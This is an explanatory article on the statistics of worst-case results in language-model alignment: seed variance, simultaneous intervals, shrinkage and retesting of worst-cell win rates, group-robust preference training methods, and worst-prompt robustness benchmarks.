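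The standard errors above cover only the choice of prompts. Training is also partly random, for instance in the order of the training examples, so a different seed gives a different model. Cho and colleagues trained DPO, ROPO and PLC-DPO with three seeds each on UltraFeedback and compared all nine models with the DPO model from the first seed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three seeds.

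| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6 ± 2.7 | 46.9 ± 3.1 | 41.3 ± 7.8 |
| ROPO | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 55.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 2.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 59.4 ± 1.5 | 54.8 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 7.0 |

The three models in the DPO row average 41.3 on Vicuna. One of them is presumably the fixed DPO model, which must score 50 against itself, so the other two average (3 × 41.3 − 50) / 2, or about 37. Either of those two, if presented as a new method, would have looked much worse than DPO, although it was DPO with another seed. A win rate of 37 is also about as low as rDPO's worst cell.

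Small test sets are only part of the reason. The other two DPO models average about 45 on the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which by the same calculation is four standard errors below 50. The first seed seems to have produced a better model than the other two. If that model was also the baseline in the main comparison, the six methods were compared against a stronger model than a typical DPO run produces, and their win rates slightly understate their performance.

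Three runs are too few to measure this variation well. If run-to-run differences follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate. Still, if results in an 80-prompt cell have a standard deviation of 7 points, as PLC-DPO's did on Vicuna, the expected minimum of sixteen such cells falls from 40 to about 38.

The same paper contains a second sign of large variation. In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B trained on UltraFeedback and the default settings, PLC-DPO's win rates on UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 and Vicuna average 65.7. In a later test of the method's sensitivity to its settings, Cho and colleagues report an average of 58.3 for what appears to be the same comparison. They do not explain the 7.4-point difference, which is larger than PLC-DPO's five-point lead in the overall table. A different seed, baseline or training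 detail could account for it. Both averages include the unstable Vicuna results, so the overall mean is probably less fragile than this difference suggests.

ROPO's failure on Nectar is unlikely to be just one bad run, because two models trained with ROPO on that data did badly. On the HH-RLHF prompts, the Qwen model scored 12.7 and the Mistral model scored only 24.8.

Larger tests can show how much of an apparent difference between runs comes from the prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, which can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They tried several learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial data better but also behaved better elsewhere. They measured the largest such gap between any two runs, which is an extreme value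 and so has the same bias as a minimum. The gap shrank to a small value as they added test questions, roughly following a power law. Random error from the choice of questions also follows a power law, shrinking with the square root of the number of questions. The large gaps in small tests were therefore probably mostly noise, and no schedule clearly avoided the harmful answers.

### Pooled scores and very small cells

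Some tables have much smaller cells than these. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can tell, from a series of pictures taken inside a physical apparatus, which controls someone operated outside it over one to six steps. It has 20 apparatuses with ten test episodes each, so a single answer changes a cell's score by ten percentage points.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model tested, got all six steps right in 68% of episodes. If its true accuracy were 68% on every apparatus, its lowest score among the 20, with ten episodes on each, would still average about 40%. It actually scored 0% on two of them. A model with 68% accuracy would fail all ten episodes on a given apparatus only about once in 90,000 tries, so chance doesn't explain these two scores. Its 40% on another apparatus could easily be due to chance.

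Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, first on correct answers and then with one of three preference methods. One of these, KTO, learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. It raised the pooled score over all 1,180 questions from 43.7% to 49.1%, but accuracy on six-step questions fell from 20.0% to 14.5%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the extra training can weaken a skill the model already had. They may be right, but the 5.5-point drop is weak evidence. There are only 200 six-step questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points if the two scores have independent errors. These questions are enough to distinguish KTO from SimPO, another preference method, which scored 31.8% on them.

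The 31.8% is an average over two seeds, so it does not show how much the runs differed. They could have scored 31.5% and 32%, or 25% and 38.5%. Lin and colleagues report the individual runs in an appendix. The pooled score also averages over all question lengths, which makes any difference between the runs even harder to see.

Pooling can also make a score look more precise than it is. The 1,180 questions come from 200 episodes, and most episodes supply six questions, each with one more step than the last. If the questions were independent, the standard error for a score near 50% would be 1.5 points. If a model got either all or none of each episode's questions right, the standard error would be about 3.5 points. The true figure is somewhere in between.

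### Intervals that hold for every cell at once

An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true value one time in twenty. With 57 cells, about three intervals will miss, and the lowest cell is more likely than most to be among them. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, 95% of the time, all 57 contain their true values.

The simplest way to construct the intervals is the Bonferroni method, which divides the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the cells. Each interval then has a 0.088% chance of missing the true win rate and extends 3.33 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. For win rates near 50%, that is 18.6 points in each direction with 80 prompts, 5.9 with 805 and 3.7 with 2,000.

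These intervals also give a range for the true minimum, which lies between the lowest of the 57 lower limits and the lowest of the 57 upper limits. For PLC-DPO, the range is about 23 to 53. The lower end comes from its MT-Bench cell (41.2 − 18.6), and the upper end comes from the cell with a win rate of 47.3 on 805 prompts. For γ-PO, the range is 24 to 48. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the table can't be used to rank these two methods. ROPO's true minimum is at most 19, well below both ranges.

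The Bonferroni method works however the errors in different cells are related, so it suits a table with shared baselines. It does assume that the prompts within each test set are independent. It also treats the trained models as fixed, so the range for PLC-DPO applies to these particular PLC-DPO and DPO models and could be too narrow for the method in general. Making the intervals hold for all six methods at once means covering 342 cells, which widens the 80-prompt intervals from 18.6 points to about 21.

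### Choosing the worst cell with one set of prompts and measuring it with another

Cross-fitting removes the downward bias by using different data to choose the worst cell and to measure it. In the procedure Rajkumar recommends for small samples, an analyst splits the data into several parts, sets one aside and finds the cell with the lowest win rate in the rest. The analyst then measures that cell using only the part set aside, repeats this for every part and averages the results.

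Cross-fitting picks the worst-looking cell in one part of the data and measures its win rate in another. Errors that made the cell look bad in the first part don't affect its result in the second, so the estimate of that cell's win rate is unbiased. But the chosen cell sometimes isn't the one with the lowest true win rate, so cross-fitting tends to overestimate the true minimum.

For example, suppose two cells have true win rates of 45% and 50%, with 80 prompts each. The ordinary minimum averages 43.7%. If the analyst splits the prompts into two halves and uses each half to pick the worse cell, the pick is right about 67% of the time, and the cross-fitted estimate averages 46.6%. The true minimum, 45%, lies between these averages, so it makes sense to report both estimates. Cross-fitting needs the result on each prompt, so it can't be done from Cho and colleagues' tables. Like the intervals,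 it doesn't account for chance variation between training runs, because all the data come from the same trained models.

Rajkumar's main proposal is instead to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, −(1/α) log(e^(−αw₁) + … + e^(−αwₙ)), where the win rates w₁, …, wₙ are fractions. When α is large, the formula is close to the true minimum but has the same lopsided errors. When α is small enough for the amount of data, its errors follow a normal distribution and an ordinary confidence interval works, but it then estimates something other than the minimum. With α at 100, a method that scored exactly 50 in all 57 cells would have a smooth minimum of 46, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of a bad cell.

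### Pulling small cells towards the average

Shrinkage starts from the idea that an extreme result in a small cell is more likely to be an error than an equally extreme result in a large one. It replaces each cell's win rate by

a × (measured win rate) + (1 − a) × (average of related cells), where a = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the cell and τ is the standard deviation of the true win rates around their average. PLC-DPO's fourteen cells on Nectar average 50.6, and the scatter of the eight cells with 805 prompts suggests that τ is about 3. For the MT-Bench cell, with 80 prompts, a is 0.22 and shrinkage raises the win rate from 41.2 to 48.5. For the Qwen cell on HH-RLHF, with 805 prompts, a is 0.74 and shrinkage raises the win rate from 47.3 to 48.1. After shrinkage, the MT-Bench cell is no longer PLC-DPO's lowest result on Nectar, though the two cells are nearly equal.

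Fairness researchers have developed better versions of this idea because they often have very little data on the groups they care about. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom only six are Hispanic women over 80. Its regression estimates results for such a group partly from related groups, such as other women and other people over 80, and also allows each combination to have its own effect. In a table of win rates, base model, training dataset and test set could replace sex, age and ethnicity.

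*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar structure and chooses the amount of shrinkage by minimising an estimate of the remaining error. The method can also use other organisations' evaluations of the same model. In tests of this version on an income classifier in 50 US states and territories, with a tenth of the data, it typically halved the error of the plain group averages and did worse in only two places.

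Both methods assume that related groups tend to have similar results, and the basic versions treat errors in different groups as independent. The second assumption is doubtful when seven cells depend on the same two trained models. Khodak and colleagues also warn that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are, and so can make a system look fairer than it is. For alignment this may be the more dangerous mistake, because if a method fails on one small test set, shrinkage will make the failure look milder. Shrinkage is a good way to estimate all the cells accurately on average, but a developer looking for the one harmful cell should keep the original number next to the adjusted one.

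### Testing the worst cell again

The most direct remedy is to retest the cell that looked worst, using new data. The first result determined which cell to retest but has no influence on the second result, so the second has no selection bias. The second result will usually be higher even if nothing has changed, because the bad luck that made the cell come out lowest is unlikely to recur.

A useful second test needs both new prompts and new training runs. If PLC-DPO's true win rate on MT-Bench after training on Nectar were 41.2%, about 250 new prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss at the 5% significance level. MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, so someone would have to write more, and the result would apply to the original test only if the new prompts were similar to the existing ones.

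Retraining both PLC-DPO and DPO with three new seeds each would take about two days. Cho and colleagues report that one 7B model took about eight hours on two RTX A6000 graphics cards with about 64,000 training pairs, and Nectar-60k is slightly smaller. Retraining only PLC-DPO would leave open the possibility that the original DPO model was unusually good.

Retesting the suspicious cell gives no information about the other 56, and one of them may be the true worst. If the suspicious cell turns out fine, it would be sensible to retest the few with the next-lowest win rates too, particularly the small ones.

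### How to read a worst-cell win rate

- Find out how many prompts the cell has before paying attention to its score. In a table of about 57 cells, a win rate below 31 with 80 prompts, below 44 with 805 or below 46 with 2,000 is probably a real loss to that particular baseline model. Anything closer to 50 could be the luck of the prompts.

- Look at the other methods in the same cell. If most of them also lose, the baseline model may have been unusually good there, and a second baseline run would be more informative than more prompts.

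- Look at the other cells from the same trained model. PLC-DPO's 41.2 is isolated, since the same model scores between 47.3 and 51.4 on the other six test sets. ROPO's 12.7 comes with six other losses, four of them by more than 20 points.

- Don't treat a good score in a small cell as proof of safety. A method with a true win rate of 40 will score 45 or more on 80 prompts nearly one time in five.

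- Don't compare worst cells from tables of different sizes. PLC-DPO's minimum is 58.1 over the seven cells with Qwen2.5-7B trained on UltraFeedback and 41.2 over all 57. The larger table includes harder conditions, and it also gives chance more opportunities to produce a low number. A rival with a minimum of 50 over seven cells of its own would look better than PLC-DPO on one comparison and worse on the other. The fair comparison uses only cells that both tables contain, with the same baseline model and the same prompts.

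## Training a model for its worst-served group

Developers can also train a model to improve its worst result. This is usually the result for one group, a part of the data or of the users that the developers defined in advance, such as the people of one country. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all preference pairs. A group that supplies 5% of the pairs has only 5% of the weight in that average, so the model can serve it badly without raising the average loss much. Worst-group training instead reduces the loss for whichever group currently has the highest loss.

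Training a model for its worst-served group is an older idea than preference optimization. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which gives more weight to groups with larger losses during training, and used it on image and text tasks. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the same approach to DPO.

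### The objective and the algorithm

Write L₁, …, L_K for the average DPO losses of K groups. Group Robust Preference Optimization looks for the model that makes the largest of these losses as small as possible:

minimise over models: max(L₁, …, L_K).

The largest group loss equals the highest weighted average α₁L₁ + … + α_K L_K that any weights can produce. Ramesh and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game in which one player adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss and the other adjusts the weights to raise it. Let N be the total number of pairs and N_g the number from group g. One update goes as follows.

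1. Draw a group at random, with probability N_g / N, and draw one preference pair from it.
2. Compute the DPO loss l on that pair and multiply the group's weight α_g by exp(η N l / N_g), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take an ordinary DPO step on the pair, multiplied by α_g N / N_g.

The factor N / N_g compensates for small groups appearing less often, so on average each group's loss counts in proportion to its weight, whatever the group's size. The multiplications accumulate, so a group with a long history of high losses has a high weight even if its latest pair was easy.

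### Two groups through two updates

Suppose 80% of the pairs come from group A and 20% from group B, and all of them compare the same two answers, X and Y, to the same prompt. Everyone in A prefers X and everyone in B prefers Y, but the model's input doesn't identify the group. Let p be the probability the model assigns to X being the better answer. The DPO loss is −log p on a pair from A and −log(1 − p) on a pair from B. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss, which is lowest at p = 0.8, where A's loss is 0.22 and B's is 1.61.

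The table starts from that point, with equal weights and both step sizes at 0.1. Training changes m, the quantity inside the DPO loss, and p = σ(m).

| | Start | After a pair from A | After a pair from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the pair | | 0.223 | 1.620 |
| Weight of A | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.314 |
| Weight of B | 0.500 | 0.493 | 0.686 |
| Multiplier on the DPO step | | 0.63 | 3.43 |
| m | 1.386 | 1.399 | 1.124 |
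| p | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.755 |

For the pair from A, N / N_g is 1.25. A's weight grows by a factor of exp(0.1 × 1.25 × 0.223) = 1.028 and is 0.507 after rescaling. The slope of the loss is 1 − p = 0.2, so m rises by 0.1 × 0.63 × 0.2 = 0.013. For the pair from B, N / N_g is 5 and the loss is much larger, so B's weight grows by a factor of 2.25. The slope is now p = 0.802, and m falls by 0.1 × 3.43 × 0.802 = 0.275. The pair from B moved the model about twenty times as far as the pair from A, although A's pairs come up four times as often.

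Further updates bring p towards 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.69, the same as before any preference training. B's loss is much lower than under ordinary DPO, but the average loss has risen from 0.50 to 0.69. When two groups have opposite preferences and the model can't distinguish between them, the worst-off group's loss is lowest when the model favours neither preference.

Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to every prompt, so the model can learn to give each group the response it prefers, even when groups disagree. They also prove that, for a given reward and a model that can represent any behaviour, the policy that is best on average is also best for the worst-served group. When prompts name the group, worst-group training can therefore help only because real models have limited capacity, data or training time.

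There is also a convergence guarantee, but only for convex losses, such as when developers train just the last layer of a model. The distance from the best possible worst-group loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of updates. The guarantee weakens if any group is very small. If the smallest group makes up 2% of the data instead of 20%, the bound requires ten times as many updates.

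### Trading average loss against worst loss

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that minimising only the largest loss may be too conservative, and propose a mixture:

(1 − χ)(μ₁L₁ + … + μ_K L_K) + χ max(L₁, …, L_K).

The developer chooses the fixed weights μ, for instance each group's share of the data. Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary weighted DPO, and setting it to 1 gives pure worst-group training. For the two groups above, with μ equal to their shares of the data, the best solutions are:

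| χ | p | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| 0.375 or more | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Increasing χ from 0 to 0.2 cuts the worst loss by 0.59 and raises the average by only 0.06. The remaining 0.33 reduction in the worst loss raises the average by another 0.13. The average rises little at first because, like other smooth losses, it is nearly flat around its minimum. A small χ is therefore a sensible first choice for a developer who cares about both.

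The choice of μ can matter as much as the choice of χ. If the two groups have equal μ, the solution is p = 0.5 even when χ is 0, so weighting the groups equally has the same effect as training for the worst-served one. Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of χ to future work, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but does not show how large the trade-off is in a real language model.

### The experiment on opinions in five countries

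Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, which pairs multiple-choice survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. Their groups were Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). They used Gemma-2B, a small open model, and named the country in each prompt. The preferred answer was the most common one in that country, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random.

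One experiment began with a round of supervised training, then compared ordinary Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) with a group-robust version of it, using five seeds. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of pushing them ever further apart. The group-robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy (the share of pairs the model ranks correctly) in the worst group, and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups.

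During training, most of the extra weight went to groups 2 and 5, for which the model already ranked answers poorly before it saw any preference pairs. If the group numbers follow the paper's order of countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has more data than any other country in the experiment, so giving more weight to small groups would have helped the wrong ones.

The experiment shows the direction of the effect on the worst-served group, but not the effect on average performance. Ramesh and colleagues plot the worst-group results without stating the values, and they give no average over the five countries for either method. The two methods also differed in more than their objectives. They were tuned separately, and the group-robust version ended up with twice the learning rate. Its rate was lowered in response to the worst group's loss, while the other method's was lowered in response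 to the average loss.

The test sets are also small, because only a tenth of the questions were used for testing, about 31 for China and 71 for Japan. An accuracy measured on 31 questions can have a standard error as high as 9 percentage points, and the lowest of five such accuracies will tend to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy for both methods.

*RLHF* (2025), a survey of alignment methods, credits group-robust DPO with narrowing the gap between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% on a benchmark called Open-Opinions, with the same average win rate. Neither the benchmark nor the figure appears in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, which report no win rates, so the claim is poor evidence that a method can improve results for the worst-served group without lowering average performance.

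Ramesh and colleagues also ran simulations with two artificial groups, 300 preference pairs and 20 seeds. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size worked almost as well as the adaptive method, and for IPO it worked equally well in one set-up. The adaptive method had a clearer advantage when one group was harder to learn. In some of those simulations, however, group-robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but chose worse actions for that group, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Testing whether a method helps the worst group therefore requires checking the actions the model chooses.

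### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group Robust Preference Optimization requires a group label on every training pair. Developers often don't have these labels, and collecting users' nationality or religion raises privacy problems. The labels also determine in advance which failures the method can correct. In the opinion experiment, if 45% of a country's people choose one answer and 40% choose another, the training data marks only the first as preferred. The model could serve people who choose the second answer badly in every country without raising any country's loss.

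One option is to infer the groups from the preferences themselves. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best explains that user's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own users and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The language model is then trained with reinforcement learning. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward, after subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and trains the language model on that group's reward.

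They use several reward models because a single one, fitted to everybody's choices, learns an average of the groups' preferences weighted by their size. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that its parameters must differ from those that suit a given group by at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where η is the group's share of the population, D is a bound on the size of the features the reward model uses, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. The minimum error is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

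Their experiments show that an average can completely hide a reward model's failure on a minority group. With equal numbers of users from two groups, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. With a ratio of ten to one, its accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority. An average that gives the groups equal weight falls from 68.6% to 56.8%. But an average over all users in the ten-to-one mixture is (10 × 71.6 + 42.0) / 11, or 68.9%, slightly higher than the 68.6% for equal groups. A developer who tested the reward model on a random sample of users would see no sign that it had become less accurate than chance for the minority.

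Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates for the two groups in each of three sets of preferences.

| Preferences | Max-min | Single reward, groups 1:1 | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
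| P3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The 1:1 column seems to be the fair comparison, because the max-min models also appear to have learned from evenly divided users. Max-min training raises the worse group's win rate by 0.8 to 5.5 points over that column, and the average of the two groups by 1.4 to 4.8. The much larger gains over the 10:1 column come partly from the more balanced data. Each win rate is based on only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the individual gains is convincing. All six win rates are higher, which is somewhat better evidence, though they share the same judge, prompts and baseline.

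After four rounds, the algorithm had put every user in the right cluster. But this was an easy case, because GPT-4 simulated each user by following one of two sets of instructions, and the algorithm was given the number of groups in advance. Real people differ in many overlapping ways, and many give only a few ratings.

The method in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require knowing who the users are. A classifier learns to sort the model's answers into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible. The language model then learns to raise the average reward overall while reducing the variance between the groups. This differs from max-min training because a model can also reduce the variance by doing worse on the higher-reward group. The average-reward part of the objective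 discourages that but doesn't rule it out.

Zheng and colleagues compared their Llama 2 model with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. GPT-4 judged the answers, counting ties as half a win. Their model's win rates were 57.3% on prompts about harmful subjects, 61.4% on requests for help and 58.2% on summaries. Without the group-based part of the method, these fell to between 50.5% and 52.5%, so reducing the gap between groups seems to have improved the average. The full method did less well against DPO, with win rates of about 50% on the harmful subjects, 59.7% on requests for help and 54.5% on summaries. The training curves show a smaller gap between the two inferred groups, but the win rates are for whole datasets, so they don't show whether the harder group got better answers.

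Inferred groups can replace labels in training, but they are less useful for checking the result. A cluster of similar preferences or a set of low-reward answers may not match any group that people care about, so a developer could not use either to find out whether Egyptian users were now better off. The developer would need a labelled test set for that, although it could be much smaller than the training data.

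*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) identifies a weakness in methods that normalise rewards within a group that appears when people's preferences produce different distributions of reward. It proposes a modification meant to treat those preferences more fairly.

### Groups with noisy or difficult data

A high loss doesn't always mean that a model could do better. Suppose a few careless annotators mislabel 30% of the pairs in their group at random, compared with 5% in everyone else's. Unless the model memorises individual pairs, its average DPO loss can't fall below 0.61 in the first group or 0.20 in the second. If the current losses are 0.62 and 0.45, worst-group training will concentrate on the first group, where the loss can fall by at most 0.01, and neglect the second, where it could fall by 0.25.

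It therefore makes sense to compare each group's loss with what is attainable for that group. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) does this, treating tasks such as coding and harmlessness as the groups. Its method, AMA, first trains a specialist model on each task's data alone and records the specialist's loss on every pair. It then trains one general model and measures its excess loss, which is how much higher its loss on a pair is than the specialist's, or zero if the general model does better. AMA averages the excess within each task and minimises the largest of these averages.

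In the example above, the specialists would have losses of about 0.61 and 0.20, so AMA would emphasize the clean group. One version, AMA-R, gives more weight to the tasks with the most excess loss, as group DRO does. The other, AMA-S, draws more of its training pairs from those tasks. Both need about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO, because training the specialists takes one extra pass through the data in total.

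Corrado and colleagues tested the parts of AMA-S separately on a mixture of helpfulness, coding and harmlessness data. Ordinary DPO that draws equally from each task averaged 45.0 over five benchmarks. Ignoring pairs on which the model had already matched the specialist raised this to 52.1. Adapting the sampling without ignoring those pairs gave 51.4, and doing both gave 53.2. Either change alone produced most of the gain. Much of the benefit may come from stopping training on a task at the right time rather than from concentrating on the worst task. When the model was allowed to surpass the specialists, its score on MBPP, a programming test, fell below that of the starting model.

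Corrado and colleagues don't compare AMA with a version that minimises the largest ordinary loss, so their results don't show how much damage noisy groups do in practice. The reply also depends on good specialists. A specialist trained on only a few hundred pairs may learn very little, which sets the target too low, or memorise them, which sets it too high.

AMA also raises a moral problem when the starting model knows little about a country, as may have been the case for the two worst groups in the opinion experiment. A specialist trained from the same model might also do badly there, and its poor result would count under AMA as the best attainable. That is reasonable for deciding how to spend a fixed amount of training, but it doesn't justify telling people in that country that the model serves them as well as it can, since the developer could collect more data or start from a better model.

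### The cost to the other groups

Worst-group training usually leaves a model with a higher average loss on the training data than the lowest the same model could reach, and never a lower one. It can still improve both the worst group's score and the average on test data, because ordinary training may overfit the easy groups and a lower average loss doesn't always mean better answers.

Corrado and colleagues give the fullest figures for judging this. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on three mixtures of data. The first number in the next table is the average benchmark score. The second is the largest gap on any benchmark between the model's score and that of the specialist for that task, calculated from their published scores.

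| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on the pooled data | 35.1; 14.4 | 49.4; 10.7 | 51.0; 4.8 |
| DPO with equal sampling of tasks | 35.5; 15.8 | 53.2; 2.1 | 45.0; 24.5 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 39.4; 4.5 | 50.5; 5.4 | 51.5; 3.8 |
| AMA-R | 41.8; 2.4 | 53.5; 1.4 | 54.4; 4.1 |
| AMA-S | 40.2; 6.7 | 53.8; 0.7 | 53.2; 3.7 |

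Both versions of AMA have higher averages than the three simpler methods on every mixture, so these results show no sign that protecting the worst task lowered the average. The evidence that they protect the worst task is less consistent. On the full mixture, their largest shortfalls are about the same as those from averaging the specialists' parameters, which needs no further training. On helpfulness and coding, AMA-S falls 6.7 points short on HumanEval, another programming test. The scores are consistent with a test of 164 problems, which would make the shortfall 11 problems, and it could be partly chance.

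The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Corrado and colleagues report an average improvement of up to 9.42 points, but this is AMA-R's lead over equal sampling on the full mixture, where equal sampling did unusually badly. AMA-R's lead over ordinary DPO on the pooled data is 3.4 points. On helpfulness and harmlessness, equal sampling comes close to every specialist, and AMA's lead over it of only 0.3 to 0.6 points hardly seems to justify twice the training.

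On the full mixture, AMA-R raised the average score by 3.4 points over ordinary DPO but did worse on Toxigen, which measures the share of answers that are not toxic. It scored 95.9 on Toxigen, compared with 99.9 for ordinary DPO, so toxic answers rose from about 0.1% to 4.1%. A developer of a homework helper for children would probably reject that trade-off. AMA-S scored 99.8 on the same test and still had a higher average than ordinary DPO, so improving on the other tasks did not require the extra toxicity.

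In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, max-min training gave the majority groups win rates at most 1.1 points below the best that any single-reward model achieved for them, and the minorities gained much more. But a model could beat the original for both groups at the same time, so their preferences were at least partly compatible. In the example with answers X and Y, the groups' preferences were incompatible, and protecting group B roughly tripled group A's loss.

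Before choosing a method, developers can compare an ordinary model with a specialist for each group. If the ordinary model is already about as good for every group, worst-group training has little to improve. Ramesh and colleagues likewise expect no significant advantage from it when groups are of similar size and difficulty. If the ordinary model falls well short for some group, group labels in the prompt and simple reweighting are worth trying before the adaptive methods. Developers can then set a minimum score for any group or task that must not get worse, such as toxicity, and reject models like the AMA-R one that fall below it, whatever their average.

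## The worst result over rewordings and repeated answers

A score in one cell of a results table is an average over many prompts, usually with one wording and one answer per prompt. But people ask for the same thing in different ways, and a model may answer the same wording differently each time. Some researchers therefore test several wordings, or collect several answers per prompt, and keep only the worst result. These scores can be very low. Part of the drop may be a real weakness in the model, but part is the same downward bias that affects worst-cell win rates.

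### RobustAlpacaEval

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, introduced a benchmark called RobustAlpacaEval. They took roughly 100 varied user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand so that all eleven versions were fluent and meant the same thing. GPT-4 Turbo compared the tested model's answers with its own. The score is GPT-4 Turbo's estimate, in percent, of the probability that the tested model's answer was better.

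For each request, they calculated the lowest, highest and mean of the eleven scores, and the standard deviation. They then averaged each of these over all requests.

| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.6 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 | 12.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 4.2 | 21.8 | 45.3 | 14.6 |
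| Llama-2-7B | 25.6 | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.5 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.2 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 | 15.6 |

Rewording a single request can change a model's score drastically. Asked in the original wording whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam, Llama-2-7B answered that it probably was and scored 99. Given one of the paraphrases, it answered that the email did not appear to be spam and scored close to zero.

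The worst column shows the score for a hypothetical user who happens to choose the model's worst wording for every request. The top model also differs by column. Llama-2-70B leads on the original wordings and the worst score, while Gemma-1.1-7B leads on the average and best scores.

Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models follow instructions better but are no more robust. From the smallest to the largest Llama model, the average score rises from 19.5 to 29.2 and the standard deviation from 13.3 to 15.6. This conclusion depends on how one measures robustness. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a weak model's scores have less room to vary. The worst score rises from 5.4 to 9.4, but as a share of the average it hardly changes, from 28% to 32%.

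### How low the worst score falls by chance

Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability 0.9 however a question is worded, and its answers are independent. The probability that k answers are all good is 0.9ᵏ, which is 73% for three answers and 31% for eleven. The probability that at least one of the eleven is good is practically 100%, so the gap between the best and worst scores would be 69 points, even though no wording is worse than any other. The gap for Llama-2-70B is 45 points.

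The table shows the same effect in real scores as in coin tosses. In every row, the best and worst scores are 2.7 to 2.9 standard deviations apart. The highest and lowest of eleven independent draws from a normal distribution are 3.2 standard deviations apart on average. The gap therefore adds little information to the standard deviation, and neither figure separates the effect of wording from chance.

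Like a worst-cell win rate, the worst score falls as the number of results grows. For Llama-2-70B, Cao and colleagues calculated it over every subset of the eleven prompts. The average worst score is 29.2 with one prompt, 21.0 with two, 17.5 with three, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with all eleven. They consider ten paraphrases enough for a stable measure, but the last one still lowers the score by half a point.

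The order of averaging and taking the minimum matters even more. RobustAlpacaEval takes the lowest score across wordings for each request, then averages over requests. Other studies compute each wording's accuracy over a whole test set, then take the lowest. For the model with a 0.9 chance of success, eleven wordings and 1,000 questions, the first order gives 31% and the second about 88.5%, yet either number could be called "worst-prompt accuracy".

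### Evidence that some wordings are worse

If different models do badly on the same wordings, random variation in each model's answers is an unlikely explanation. Cao and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all models rank the wordings identically. W was 0.24 over all seven models and 0.55 over the two Gemma models. Random rankings give an average W of one divided by the number of models, which is 0.14 for seven models and 0.50 for two. Both results therefore correspond to an average rank correlation of only about 0.1 between pairs of models, even though a W of 0.24 is usually labelled weak agreement and 0.55 strong. Some wordings seem to be slightly worse for most models.

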